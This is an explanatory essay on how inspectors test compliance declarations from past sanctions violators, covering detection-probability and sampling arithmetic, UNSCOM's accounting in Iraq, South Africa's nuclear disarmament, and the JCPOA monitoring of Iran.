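# Verifying compliance declarations from parties with a record of breaking sanctions

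## What a compliance declaration is, and what a record of violations does to it

A compliance declaration is a regulated party's own statement that its holdings, actions or shipments comply with the rules. A government that joins an arms agreement lists its stocks, a trader in sanctioned oil attests to the price it paid, and a company that buys controlled electronics states who will use them and where. Sanctions, export controls, arms agreements, and newer rules on advanced AI chips and AI model training all depend on such declarations. Regulators often have to work with declarations from past violators, meaning states, companies or people already found to have broken the rules they now claim to follow. The value of these declarations depends mostly on how well someone can test them, and a record of violations means they need much more testing.

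### Why regulators ask the party itself

Regulators ask suspects to report on themselves partly because it saves money. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to an economic model in which an authority catches only some offenders. They found that the authority need not spend money detecting people who report their own harmful acts, and that those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. The model covers only people who admit violations. When a party declares itself fully compliant, the saving comes instead from giving inspectors a list to check, so they don't have to search from scratch.

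Another reason is that a plant's operator knows what is in each container and how it got there, while an outsider would need months to work this out and might need permission to enter.

A written statement also commits its author. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, through a system it calls safeguards. Many states have signed an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) asks a state with nothing to report under one of the protocol's headings to write "nothing to declare". A state could excuse a blank as an oversight, but a written "nothing to declare" is harder to explain once an inspector finds something undeclared, and the inspector does not have to prove what it was for.

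The main forms differ in what they commit the author to:

- A **stockpile declaration** is an inventory at a given date. A state whose safeguards agreement has just entered into force owes the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material subject to safeguards, within 30 days of the end of that month.
- A **periodic report** keeps the inventory current. States report changes in their nuclear stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur.
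- An **attestation** is a signed statement of one fact, such as a price paid, on which others in a transaction may rely. A bank or insurer further down the chain usually has no independent view of that fact.
- An **end-user statement** is a buyer's written account of who will use controlled goods, where and for what. It is partly a promise, so it can be true on the day of signature and false six months later.

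A periodic report can be much more useful when the party filing it must commit to its figures before knowing whether anyone will check them. Some nuclear fuel plants send operating data, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Correctness is easier to test because inspectors know what to check and where. If a declaration lists the number of cylinders in a particular hall and the amount of uranium in each, an inspector can go there, count the cylinders and weigh them. To test completeness, an inspector has to search for undeclared items without a description or location, and finding nothing may only mean that the search was in the wrong place.

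Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear material at declared sites. The agency then discovered undeclared material at undeclared locations in several states, including Iraq. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the additional protocol in 1997. The agency checks completeness using evidence from outside the declaration. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and analyse the micrometre-sized particles they pick up, while analysts study satellite images, trade records and tips from other governments. Even the agency's most favourable verdict, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, rests on having found no indication to the contrary, and the IAEA concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

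A bad declaration can hide three kinds of misconduct, which do not always occur together: failing to report, reporting falsely, and breaking the underlying rule. A state that keeps a small stock off its books, and never uses it for weapons, has failed to report. A plant operator that removes uranium and leaves the ledger unchanged has both broken the underlying rule and reported falsely, and only a measurement of the tampered containers will show it. A thief may instead remove the uranium and adjust the ledger to match. The loss then appears as "material unaccounted for", the gap between what the books lead an inspector to expect and what is physically there. This thief has broken the rule without falsifying a record, and hopes that the plant's ordinary measurement error is large enough to explain the gap.

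It matters which of these a past violator did, because whoever checks its next declaration has to rule out a willingness to deceive. A falsified report is evidence of that willingness, while a missing one can come from poor bookkeeping.

### Who does the checking

A standing inspectorate, such as the IAEA's, has rights of access written into an agreement, but those rights are limited. On routine inspections under the usual agreement, inspectors may only visit agreed points in a plant and see its records. To go further, they need either a special inspection, after consulting the state, or the additional protocol, which lets them into other locations on 24 hours' notice (two hours for a building on a site where they are already inspecting). Where its rights are too limited, the agency can decline to vouch for the state. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports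 that the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that still use the original 1974 version of a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material.

A panel of experts has no such rights. It consists of independent specialists appointed to investigate and report on breaches of UN sanctions, but it has no power to compel or punish. They rely on ship movements, seized cargo, commercial records and whatever governments choose to hand over. This evidence can prove a declaration false but can hardly ever show that one is complete.

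An auditor or monitor inside a company has close access to ledgers, staff and internal messages, but only within the scope set by a contract or legal settlement. The monitor may never see dealings that the company routes through an outside firm.

### What a record does to a clean result

Suppose a check has a 70% chance of revealing a violation that exists (its detection probability) and never flags a compliant party. A regulator uses it on a party it thought 10% likely to be violating, and the result is clean. Out of 1,000 such parties, 100 would be violating, and the check would miss 30 of them. All 900 compliant parties would pass. So 30 of the 930 clean results, or about 3%, would belong to violators.

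Now take a party with a record, which the regulator thought 60% likely to be violating. Of 1,000 parties like that, 600 are violating and 180 of those slip through, alongside 400 honest ones. A clean result leaves the party about 31% likely to be in violation. In general, if p is the suspicion beforehand and d the detection probability,

suspicion after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

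To bring the second party down to the same 3%, the regulator needs a check that finds about 98% of violations, whereas a check that finds just over two-thirds was enough for the first party.

The 60% is an illustration, and nobody can reliably measure such a figure for a real state or company. Inspectorates mostly avoid stating one. The IAEA analyses how a state could acquire weapons material, but deliberately doesn't judge whether the state intends to. When the agency plans for a 90% detection probability, it means a 90% chance of detecting a diversion if one occurs, not 90% certainty that none has occurred.

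A party's history affects such systems in another way, by changing how much checking is done. The IAEA adjusts its plan for each state partly on its past experience of applying safeguards there. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard for inspecting plant shipments for pests, allows the required confidence level to vary with "historical evidence of non-compliance". ISO 28596 (2022), a standard for audit sampling, sorts cases into low, middle and high trust and permits smaller samples as trust rises. The arithmetic supports the direction of these adjustments, but it is less clear whether they are large enough, since raising the detection rate from 70% to 98% means cutting misses from 30 in 100 to 2.

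### How many items to test

Inspectors rarely test everything, so detection probability usually comes down to sampling. Take a declaration that lists many items, of which a share f is false, and a test that recognises a false item with chance s. One randomly drawn item exposes the falsehood with chance s × f, because the draw has to land on a false item and the test then has to recognise it. The draw fails to do so with chance 1 − s × f, and n draws all fail with that chance multiplied by itself n times. Hence

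detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − s × f)^n

If 10% of the items are false and the inspector tests 22, the chance of finding at least one false item is 90% with a perfect test (s = 1) and 68% with a test that recognises half of the false items (s = 0.5). To reach 90% with the weaker test, the inspector must test 45 items, the same number that the IPPC tables give for large consignments. If s = 0, the chance is zero however large the sample. For example, an inspector who only weighs sealed crates can't detect that the contents have been replaced with scrap of the same weight, even by weighing every crate.

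The formula does not cover items missing from the list, because a sample can only include listed items. Even a perfect sample of a declaration therefore tests its correctness but not its completeness.

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses items at random, each with the same chance of selection. If the inspected party can influence the choice, or predict it in time to correct or hide false items, the percentages are meaningless. The formula also assumes that the sample is small relative to the population; the IPPC sets the limit at 5% of the lot. Above that, the formula understates the chance of finding a false item, because each accurate item the inspector sets aside raises the proportion of false ones among the rest.

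For small populations the IAEA uses a different approximation, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of items to test, N the total number of items, β the chance of a miss that the agency will accept, and D the smallest number of items a cheater would have to falsify. A few large falsifications therefore take much more testing to find than many small ones. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented but realistic enrichment plant where one store holds 500 cylinders, each with 60 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). The IAEA treats 75 kg, in uranium of this grade, as roughly enough for a bomb, so a cheater needs to empty only two cylinders. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors would have to test 342 of the 500.

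The cheater can also influence f and s. If it empties a few containers, inspectors are less likely to measure one of them but more likely to notice the loss if they do. Taking a little from many containers has the opposite effect. Bevill and colleagues therefore assume that the cheater picks the split least likely to expose it, and they report the probability of detection for that split. In their example plant, with 1,800 cylinders in three stores and 137 planned measurements, the cheater does best by taking about four fifths of the stolen material from one store and a fifth from another. The inspectors would catch it 11.2% of the time.

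A party that has deceived inspectors before has some experience of what they test for, so a careful checker would not only be more suspicious of that party but also lower its estimate of s.

### Disbelieving a true declaration

Unlike the check in the example above, real checks sometimes flag honest declarations. If each item test has a 1% chance of flagging an honest item, an entirely true declaration of 22 items has a 20% chance of setting off at least one alarm. If the check also detects 70% of violations, an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 28% for the party that started under less suspicion, and from 60% to 84% for the party with a record.

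Inspectorates limit the risk of wrongly accusing an honest party in two ways. First, they treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* describes how the IAEA compares reported and measured values item by item and investigates the cause when a difference exceeds a threshold. Second, they set that threshold high. The IAEA flags a possible theft only when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations below the declared value, which for 22 correctly declared items cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 3%. But a high threshold also makes it harder to catch a thief who takes a little at a time. With an instrument whose typical error is 5%, the formula in Bevill and colleagues gives a 50% chance of recognising a container with 15% of its contents gone, and under 2% for one missing 5%.

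Remaining doubt does the most harm to a past violator that really has stopped. Suppose a regulator will relax only when its suspicion falls below 5%, and uses a check that catches 70% of violations. A party that starts at 60% suspicion must pass three times in a row, while one that starts at 10% must pass only once. Even this assumes that each check could catch what the last one missed. Repeating the same check adds almost nothing if the violation involves something that isn't on the list being checked. A regulator can therefore reject a true declaration, as several governments did with Iraq's in 2002.

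## Iraq and South Africa: false declarations, then true ones

In December 2002 Iraq told the UN that it had no banned weapons left. This was essentially true of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Several governments still rejected the declaration, because Iraq had spent much of the previous eleven years filing false ones. South Africa had also built weapons in secret and destroyed them before any inspector arrived, yet the IAEA accepted its account within about two years. Secret destruction alone therefore can't explain why so few believed Iraq.

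### The duty to declare

In April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, and anything connected with nuclear weapons. Iraq had to state locations, amounts and types, then give everything up under international supervision. The Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, for the chemical, biological and missile work, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Both could also inspect sites Iraq had not declared. The ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

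Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, covered only some of its chemical weapons and missiles, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. In August the Council demanded "full, final and complete" disclosures. In September IAEA inspectors found a large collection of papers on Iraq's effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took back some of the papers, and the inspectors refused to surrender a second set.

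In March 1992 Iraq admitted to 89 more missiles, and to chemical weapons, that it had never declared. It said it had destroyed most of them in the summer of 1991. Destroying them without international supervision broke the resolution and probably did more lasting damage than the original omissions. Inspectors can find and count hidden missiles, but they can't reliably work out from scrap how many missiles a government destroyed without keeping records.

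UNSCOM eventually established that Iraq had destroyed 83 missiles that summer, not the 89 it had claimed. It concluded that Iraq had inflated the figure to cover undeclared missile tests and attempts to build its own missiles and engines. If inspectors accept claims of destruction without proof, a cheater can use them to account for anything it wants to hide.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

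Iraq said that its biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic military research between 1986 and 1990 and writing ten papers. UNSCOM doubted this. In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to match what Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for. The most revealing item was growth media, the nutrient mixtures that laboratories use to grow bacteria.

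Iraq admitted that a state importing agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, and said it was for hospital laboratories. UNSCOM compared this explanation with Iraq's other figures in a report published in April 1995 (UN, 1995). Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the product for four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used a tonne at most.

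The packaging was also wrong for diagnostic laboratories, which normally buy media in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once opened. These media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The agency had bought only a few types, which were not the ones hospitals used most but were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and the health ministry had kept buying small packs through its own import division. The ministry bought a few kilograms of two kinds of media only months after the agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two.

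UNSCOM then counted the remaining media and found about 22 tonnes in storage. Another 17 tonnes were missing, enough for at least 85 years of hospital use. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them after the war, along with all the paperwork. By this account, the drums had gone only to regions that later had riots, and none had gone to hospitals around Baghdad, where there were no riots. No one had resupplied the looted hospitals, although tonnes of the same media sat in storage in good condition. Iraq once produced delivery documents but later admitted it had "recreated" them.

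The quantities of media showed that the hospital story could not be true, and the drums and types of media suggested that Iraq had made biological weapons agents, though none of this located any anthrax. Other evidence supported the same conclusion. A factory at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal-feed plant, had costly air filters that feed production does not need. Iraq had falsified the end-user certificate for one of its fermenters, naming another site and another organisation. Iraq denied trying to order virulent anthrax strains, but a foreign supplier confirmed that it had. UNSCOM did not call this proof, but reported a "high risk" that Iraq had made biological weapons agents.

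On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents in quantity. UNSCOM had forced this admission through its accounting, without inspectors finding a weapon.

### What the accounting missed

Iraq still denied that it had put any of these agents into weapons. It drafted a new declaration that month, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had worked backwards from the published gap, adjusting the production and consumption figures until the missing media seemed to be accounted for. When inspectors tell a suspect exactly which figures don't balance, he learns what his next declaration has to explain. UNSCOM advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but on 4 August Iraq submitted much the same account.

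Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for hiding information and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August it withdrew the two-week-old declaration and admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also admitted to making at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. On 20 August an Iraqi general directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm he said had belonged to Hussein Kamel. Inspectors found boxes holding over half a million pages of documents in a locked chicken house there.

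In June, UNSCOM told the Council that most of the work on Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles was complete. In its October report, which the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) passed to the Council, UNSCOM said it now had no reliable count of either chemical munitions or missiles. Iraq had declared only laboratory-scale production of VX, a nerve agent, between April 1987 and September 1988. The new documents showed that the programme ran from at least May 1985 to December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale.

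Inspectors had uncovered the production of biological agents by comparing purchases with uses, but the weapons came to light only because a senior official left. UNSCOM observed that, before August, Iraq had mostly admitted things only when inspectors clearly had information from other sources. How much Iraq admitted therefore depended more on what inspectors already knew than on what it had done.

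### The methods after 1995

UNSCOM later reviewed its methods in a report that Türk and van Walsum (1999), the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN, circulated under a *Letter dated 27 January 1999*. UNSCOM acknowledged that its early favourable conclusions had generally come from accepting Iraq's declarations at face value. After 1995, it looked for documents and physical remains that could contradict those declarations.

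Sampling produced some of the best evidence. Iraq had said that certain missile warheads never contained chemical agents. Inspectors dug up fragments of the warheads at the destruction sites, and laboratories found breakdown products of VX on them. Iraq also said it had lost 550 mustard-gas shells, and that these no longer mattered because their contents would have degraded long ago. But when inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, the agent was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years.

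Documents could cast doubt on the declared figures that the rest of the accounting relied on. In July 1998 an inspector found an air force record of the chemical bombs that Iraq had dropped on Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it from her. It listed about 13,000 bombs, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. The 6,500 bombs that made up the difference would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. By overstating how many bombs it had used, Iraq could have kept some undeclared, much as it had done with missiles by overstating how many it had destroyed.

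UNSCOM monitored Iraq's current activity with cameras, tags and unannounced visits. The cameras recorded Iraqi staff still running machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to shut down and destroy. Iraq could keep shorter-range missiles, but three times a year it had to present 10% of those that could be converted to longer range, selected by UNSCOM. If UNSCOM chose at random, a single altered missile had a 73% chance of escaping all three checks in a year, but ten altered missiles had only about a 4% chance of all escaping.

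Interviews filled gaps in the paperwork, though some of the people interviewed were plainly afraid of the Iraqi officials sitting beside them.

These methods were much better at testing what Iraq had declared than at finding what it had left out. UNSCOM conceded that many of its calculations started from totals that Iraq had supplied and nobody had independently confirmed. For biological weapons, it did not attempt an overall balance because it trusted neither the starting totals nor the figures for what had been used or destroyed.

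In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that banned weapons remained or certify that Iraq had complied. UNSCOM refused, reasoning that Iraq controlled the most important information, so moving the burden of proof to the inspectors would have made serious error likely. That seems right for a party with Iraq's record, but a party that really has destroyed both its weapons and its records must then prove a negative without its best evidence. The inspectors left in December 1998 without settling whether Iraq had complied.

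### The declaration of December 2002

Inspections resumed in November 2002 under a successor body, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Blix told reporters on 19 December that it gave "relatively little" evidence about weapons programmes beyond some material on the years since 1998 (UN News, *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*, 2002).

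The following month, Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council that most of Iraq's declaration was a reprint of earlier documents, with no new evidence to settle the old questions. Iraq had resubmitted a 1999 paper without a table showing the import of some 650 kg of growth media, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because the pages had been renumbered. He also had no convincing evidence that Iraq had destroyed the 8,500 litres of anthrax it admitted to making.

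By then UNMOVIC had made about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites. Iraq had let inspectors into every site they asked to see, promptly in all but one case. Inspectors had found a small number of empty chemical warheads, a laboratory quantity of a mustard-gas ingredient, and some 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home. That was little for a country believed to have many weapons, and it should have lowered suspicion somewhat. But only a little over 20 of the sites were new to inspectors, and clean results at the other 200 or so were weak evidence about places nobody had thought to visit.

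By the time of the declaration, Iraq had also tested one new missile to 183 km, beyond the 150 km limit, and imported 380 rocket engines in breach of sanctions. It disclosed the missile programmes but described them as permitted. Iraq was therefore telling the truth about its main weapons stocks while breaking lesser rules and apparently doctoring a document, and inspectors had no obvious way to distinguish this from a larger deception.

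Blix declined to presume either that Iraq had weapons or that it did not, telling the Council that "presumptions do not solve the problem." UNMOVIC withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, and the US-led invasion began the next day.

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It quickly became evident that the weapons did not exist (War on the Rocks, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). In its biological findings, however, the group (2004) reported that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to produce its own growth media, and suspected that Iraq meant to resume the weapons programme one day. But it had no direct evidence that Iraq had used these media to grow anthrax after 1991.

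Analysts went wrong partly by misreading the accounts. The gap between what Iraq had made and what it could prove it had destroyed is an upper limit on what might remain, not an estimate of what does. The main American intelligence estimate included the sentence "The nature and amounts of Iraq's stored BW [biological warfare] material remain unresolved," which a US Senate inquiry discussed in a chapter with that heading. By writing "stored", the analysts had already assumed that such material existed.

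It's uncertain whether a better declaration would have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two camps. One holds that the Bush administration acted mainly from fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, in which case convincing evidence might have mattered a great deal. The other holds that the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case no Iraqi document could have satisfied it.

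### The cheater's dilemma and its rivals

Iraq suffered heavily from suspicion about weapons it no longer had, yet failed to dispel that suspicion. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraqi leaders had two bad options. Revealing more would make the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial would also keep the sanctions in place. She adds that the leaders had trouble controlling the people responsible for carrying out their decisions.

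Iraq's admissions in 1995 made its formal position worse. UNSCOM had been telling the Security Council that the missile and chemical work was nearly finished, but after the admissions it reopened both files and demanded new declarations. Part of the damage came from the way Iraq confessed in stages, since its admission of 1 July was itself false about weapons and was discredited within seven weeks. But even a full confession would have shown that Iraq's previous declarations were lies, a problem that a party with no false declarations behind it doesn't have.

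Some evidence also supports the point about control. The Iraqi government claimed in August 1995 that Hussein Kamel had hidden information without the leadership's knowledge. This claim was convenient because he had just fled. But newly available Iraqi records used by Braut-Hegghammer also show disagreement inside the state about what to disclose and what to deny. If officials hide things from one another, even a government that wants to make an honest declaration may not know enough to do it.

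A different explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to keep believing that he had chemical and biological weapons. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM in 1995 that they had regarded such weapons as a useful counter to a larger force, and a government that had relied on them might well want to hide their loss. But this explains why Iraq built the weapons, and explains little about its conduct once they were gone. Bluffing could help explain why Iraq refused inspections for most of the period from 1998 to 2002. It is a poor explanation for the invented hospital records, which were meant to convince UNSCOM that there had been no weapons programme, or for the 2002 declaration, in which Iraq denied having any weapons.

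Iraqi leaders may instead have believed that sanctions would stay whatever they did. They had some grounds for this, because a single permanent member of the Council could block relief from the export ban. But their bargaining over relief in 1995 suggests they still thought it possible. In May Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered to deal with the biological issue if UNSCOM and the IAEA gave assurances that the other files were closed. At the end of June he said that UNSCOM's latest report was positive enough to proceed, and the first admission followed the next day. By mid-July Saddam Hussein was threatening to end cooperation unless the Council moved on sanctions, so hope of relief may have faded quickly. Despair is a more plausible motive for the obstruction of later years.

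In the early 1990s, Iraq lied simply because it had things to hide. UNSCOM reported that Iraq had acknowledged deciding in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial prohibited weapons and capabilities. The dilemma better explains why Iraq found it so hard to stop lying once it had less to hide. Fear of Iran and pessimism about sanctions may also have discouraged it from trying.

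### South Africa

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September. Four days later the agency's member states asked it to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear plants and material was complete. *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, by three IAEA officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), describes how a team began that November by comparing the list with operating and accounting records from the time of production and analysing the type and quantity of the material. The work took months and depended on South Africa's help in opening disused plants and old archives.

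Operating records can test completeness because enrichment obeys simple arithmetic. A plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and splits it into an enriched product and depleted waste, known as tails. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to end up in one or the other, apart from small losses. If F is the uranium fed in, and x_f, x_p and x_t are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails, then

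product = F × (x_f − x_t) / (x_p − x_t)

Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into a product with 90% uranium-235, leaving tails with 0.3%. It should have made about 458 kg of product. If the owner declares 347 kg, the inspector has to find out what happened to the other 111 kg, which by the IAEA's estimate is enough for about four bombs.

The owner might answer that the tails actually contained 0.4%, which would lower the expected product to 347 kg. Inspectors can check this by measuring the remaining tails and comparing the result with the plant's daily logs. To hide the missing product, a forger would have to alter years of records consistently and make them match the waste still in storage. The calculation can therefore reveal material that isn't on the owner's list, which sampling the listed items cannot do.

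On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had a "limited nuclear deterrent capability" and had since dismantled it. The programme involved seven devices of a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another, and South Africa is believed to have completed six. The IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to its team and widened its inquiry to cover the old weapons programme. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) recounts that South Africa invited the IAEA to visit every site involved. The agency eventually found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete.

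South Africa, too, claimed to have already destroyed all the weapons components, including drawings and computer software, according to a note from the time archived as *South Africa* (2023). But it had kept the operating records, the plants and the uranium, and it let the agency use them. Iraq insisted for four years that it had destroyed all its documents, although security officials had collected many of them for safekeeping. In January 2003, Blix said that South Africa had decided on its own to disarm and welcomed inspection as a way to build confidence, whereas Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament even then.

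South Africa kept its past weapons work secret for 20 months after joining the treaty, which did not oblige it to reveal that work. Inspectors soon grew suspicious because the declared inventory included a large amount of weapon-grade uranium metal. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

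South Africa's confession set inspectors back less than Iraq's because South Africa had already declared the uranium. De Klerk's announcement explained why the country had so much of it, but did not overturn the figures that inspectors had spent months checking. Iraq's admissions of August 1995 invalidated its earlier figures for missiles, chemical munitions and biological agents, and inspectors had to start again.

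South Africa also had an easier claim to prove. Its bombs depended on highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and making it leaves waste that inspectors can measure years later. Iraq's nuclear programme was likewise easier to deal with than its biological one. The IAEA removed the weapons-usable material and destroyed the large nuclear facilities. Inspectors have no comparable check for anthrax, because a small surviving culture is enough to grow a new stock.

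## Iran: an inspection system designed for a party assumed to cheat

Iran's nuclear programme, like South Africa's, depended on enriched uranium, so inspectors had a good chance of accounting for it. But South Africa had opened its plants and records by choice, while Iran had built two enrichment plants in secret. In 2015 Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States therefore negotiated an agreement with Iran, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA), that was meant to leave inspectors very little to take on trust. Until 2021 inspectors could check most of what Iran declared under the agreement. By November 2026 they could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was.

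### A record of hidden plants

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, neither of which Iran had declared. Some heavy-water reactors are good at making plutonium, the main bomb material besides highly enriched uranium. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to tell the IAEA about Natanz, because the rule it then followed required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That argument did not apply to the uranium Iran had secretly imported in 1991 and later processed.

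The IAEA's 35-nation board of governors found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the UN Security Council in February 2006, as Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* recounts. The Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposing sanctions, but Iran kept enriching. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, a few days before American, British and French leaders exposed it. Iran had earlier accepted, then renounced, a stricter rule requiring it to declare a plant as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA held that Iran could not renounce the rule on its own.

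### How the agreement avoided relying on Iran's word

The nuclear terms, published as *Annex I* by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), start with numerical limits. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235. All of them had to be of an old type and at Natanz. For 15 years, it could not enrich above 3.67% uranium-235 or hold more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas. That much gas contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb when highly enriched. Numerical limits let inspectors identify a violation without judging Iran's intentions, because holding 310 kg breaks the limit whatever the gas is for. But someone has to be able to measure an excess to detect it.

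To enrich uranium in secret, Iran would need a hidden supply of uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors were to monitor both. For 25 years they would track uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore, to the plant at Isfahan that turns it into gas. For 20 years they would monitor the production of rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints between them. If Iran diverted powder or parts from these declared sites, inspectors would find a shortfall in the accounts. They would miss any mine or workshop that Iran had never declared, and any parts that Iran had hidden before the monitoring began.

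At Natanz the IAEA also attached instruments to the pipes that carried enriched gas. One detector counted gamma rays from uranium-235, while pressure and temperature sensors showed how much gas was in the pipe. Together, these readings gave the enrichment level continuously, whereas inspectors otherwise had to take samples and wait for a laboratory. The instruments would quickly detect a switch from 3.67% to 20%, but only in the pipes they were attached to.

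If inspectors suspected a site that Iran had not declared, they had to give their reasons and ask for an explanation. If the answer didn't satisfy them, they could request access, and Iran then had 14 days to reach an arrangement with them. After that, a commission of the six powers, Iran and the EU had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The total limit of 24 days was meant to prevent the long obstruction that UN inspectors had met in Iraq. Iran would struggle to remove every trace of uranium from a building in that time, but could easily remove computers or the evidence of a test with ordinary explosives.

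Iran could buy listed nuclear goods, and listed industrial goods with nuclear uses, only through a channel in which the commission reviewed each proposed purchase and the Security Council approved it, so a listed item that arrived any other way was evidence of a violation. The IAEA or the exporting government could check where approved goods had gone. The channel could not detect smuggling, or purchases of goods just below the listed specifications.

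The last element was a suspended penalty. *Resolution 2231* (2015) lifted the UN Security Council's sanctions on Iran but kept a way to restore them. Any participating state could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto, because a veto would only block the resolution that kept the relief in place. This provision made being caught worse for Iran, as long as the agreement gave Iran something it did not want to lose, but it could not itself detect a breach.

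The layers of inspection were more likely to expose cheating together than separately. Suppose a secret effort must obtain uranium, convert it to gas, make centrifuges and run an enrichment plant. If each step has an illustrative 40% chance of exposure, and the chances are independent, the whole effort stays hidden only 13% of the time. Real chances are not independent, since a state that hides one workshop well can probably hide another. A state that already has spare gas and centrifuges can skip the first three steps, which raises its chance of staying hidden to 60%. The design therefore depended on inspectors knowing what Iran had at the start and keeping track of everything it made afterwards.

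### How inspectors lost the record

The IAEA began monitoring under the agreement on 16 January 2016. From then until President Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, the agency's regular reports showed Iran's enriched uranium within the limit. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water by less than a tonne, and inspectors noticed both times.

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to break them openly. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran dropped its commitments step by step from 8 May 2019 and abandoned the rest, including the additional protocol, on 23 February 2021. Inspectors lost access to centrifuge workshops, undeclared sites and information on uranium ore concentrate. Some cameras continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings and had the cameras removed in June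 2022.

What inspectors lost was continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where controlled items have been since someone last verified them. For centrifuges the record works like a running total:

centrifuges now = centrifuges at the last count + made since − scrapped since

While cameras covered rotor production, inspectors had their own evidence of how many centrifuges Iran could have made. After that coverage ended, they had only Iran's figure. If, for example, they had counted 10,000 machines in 2021 and later found 14,000, they could have checked all 14,000 against Iran's declaration and confirmed that it was correct. But they could not have told whether it was complete, because Iran might have made 4,000 machines in the meantime, or made 6,000 and hidden 2,000.

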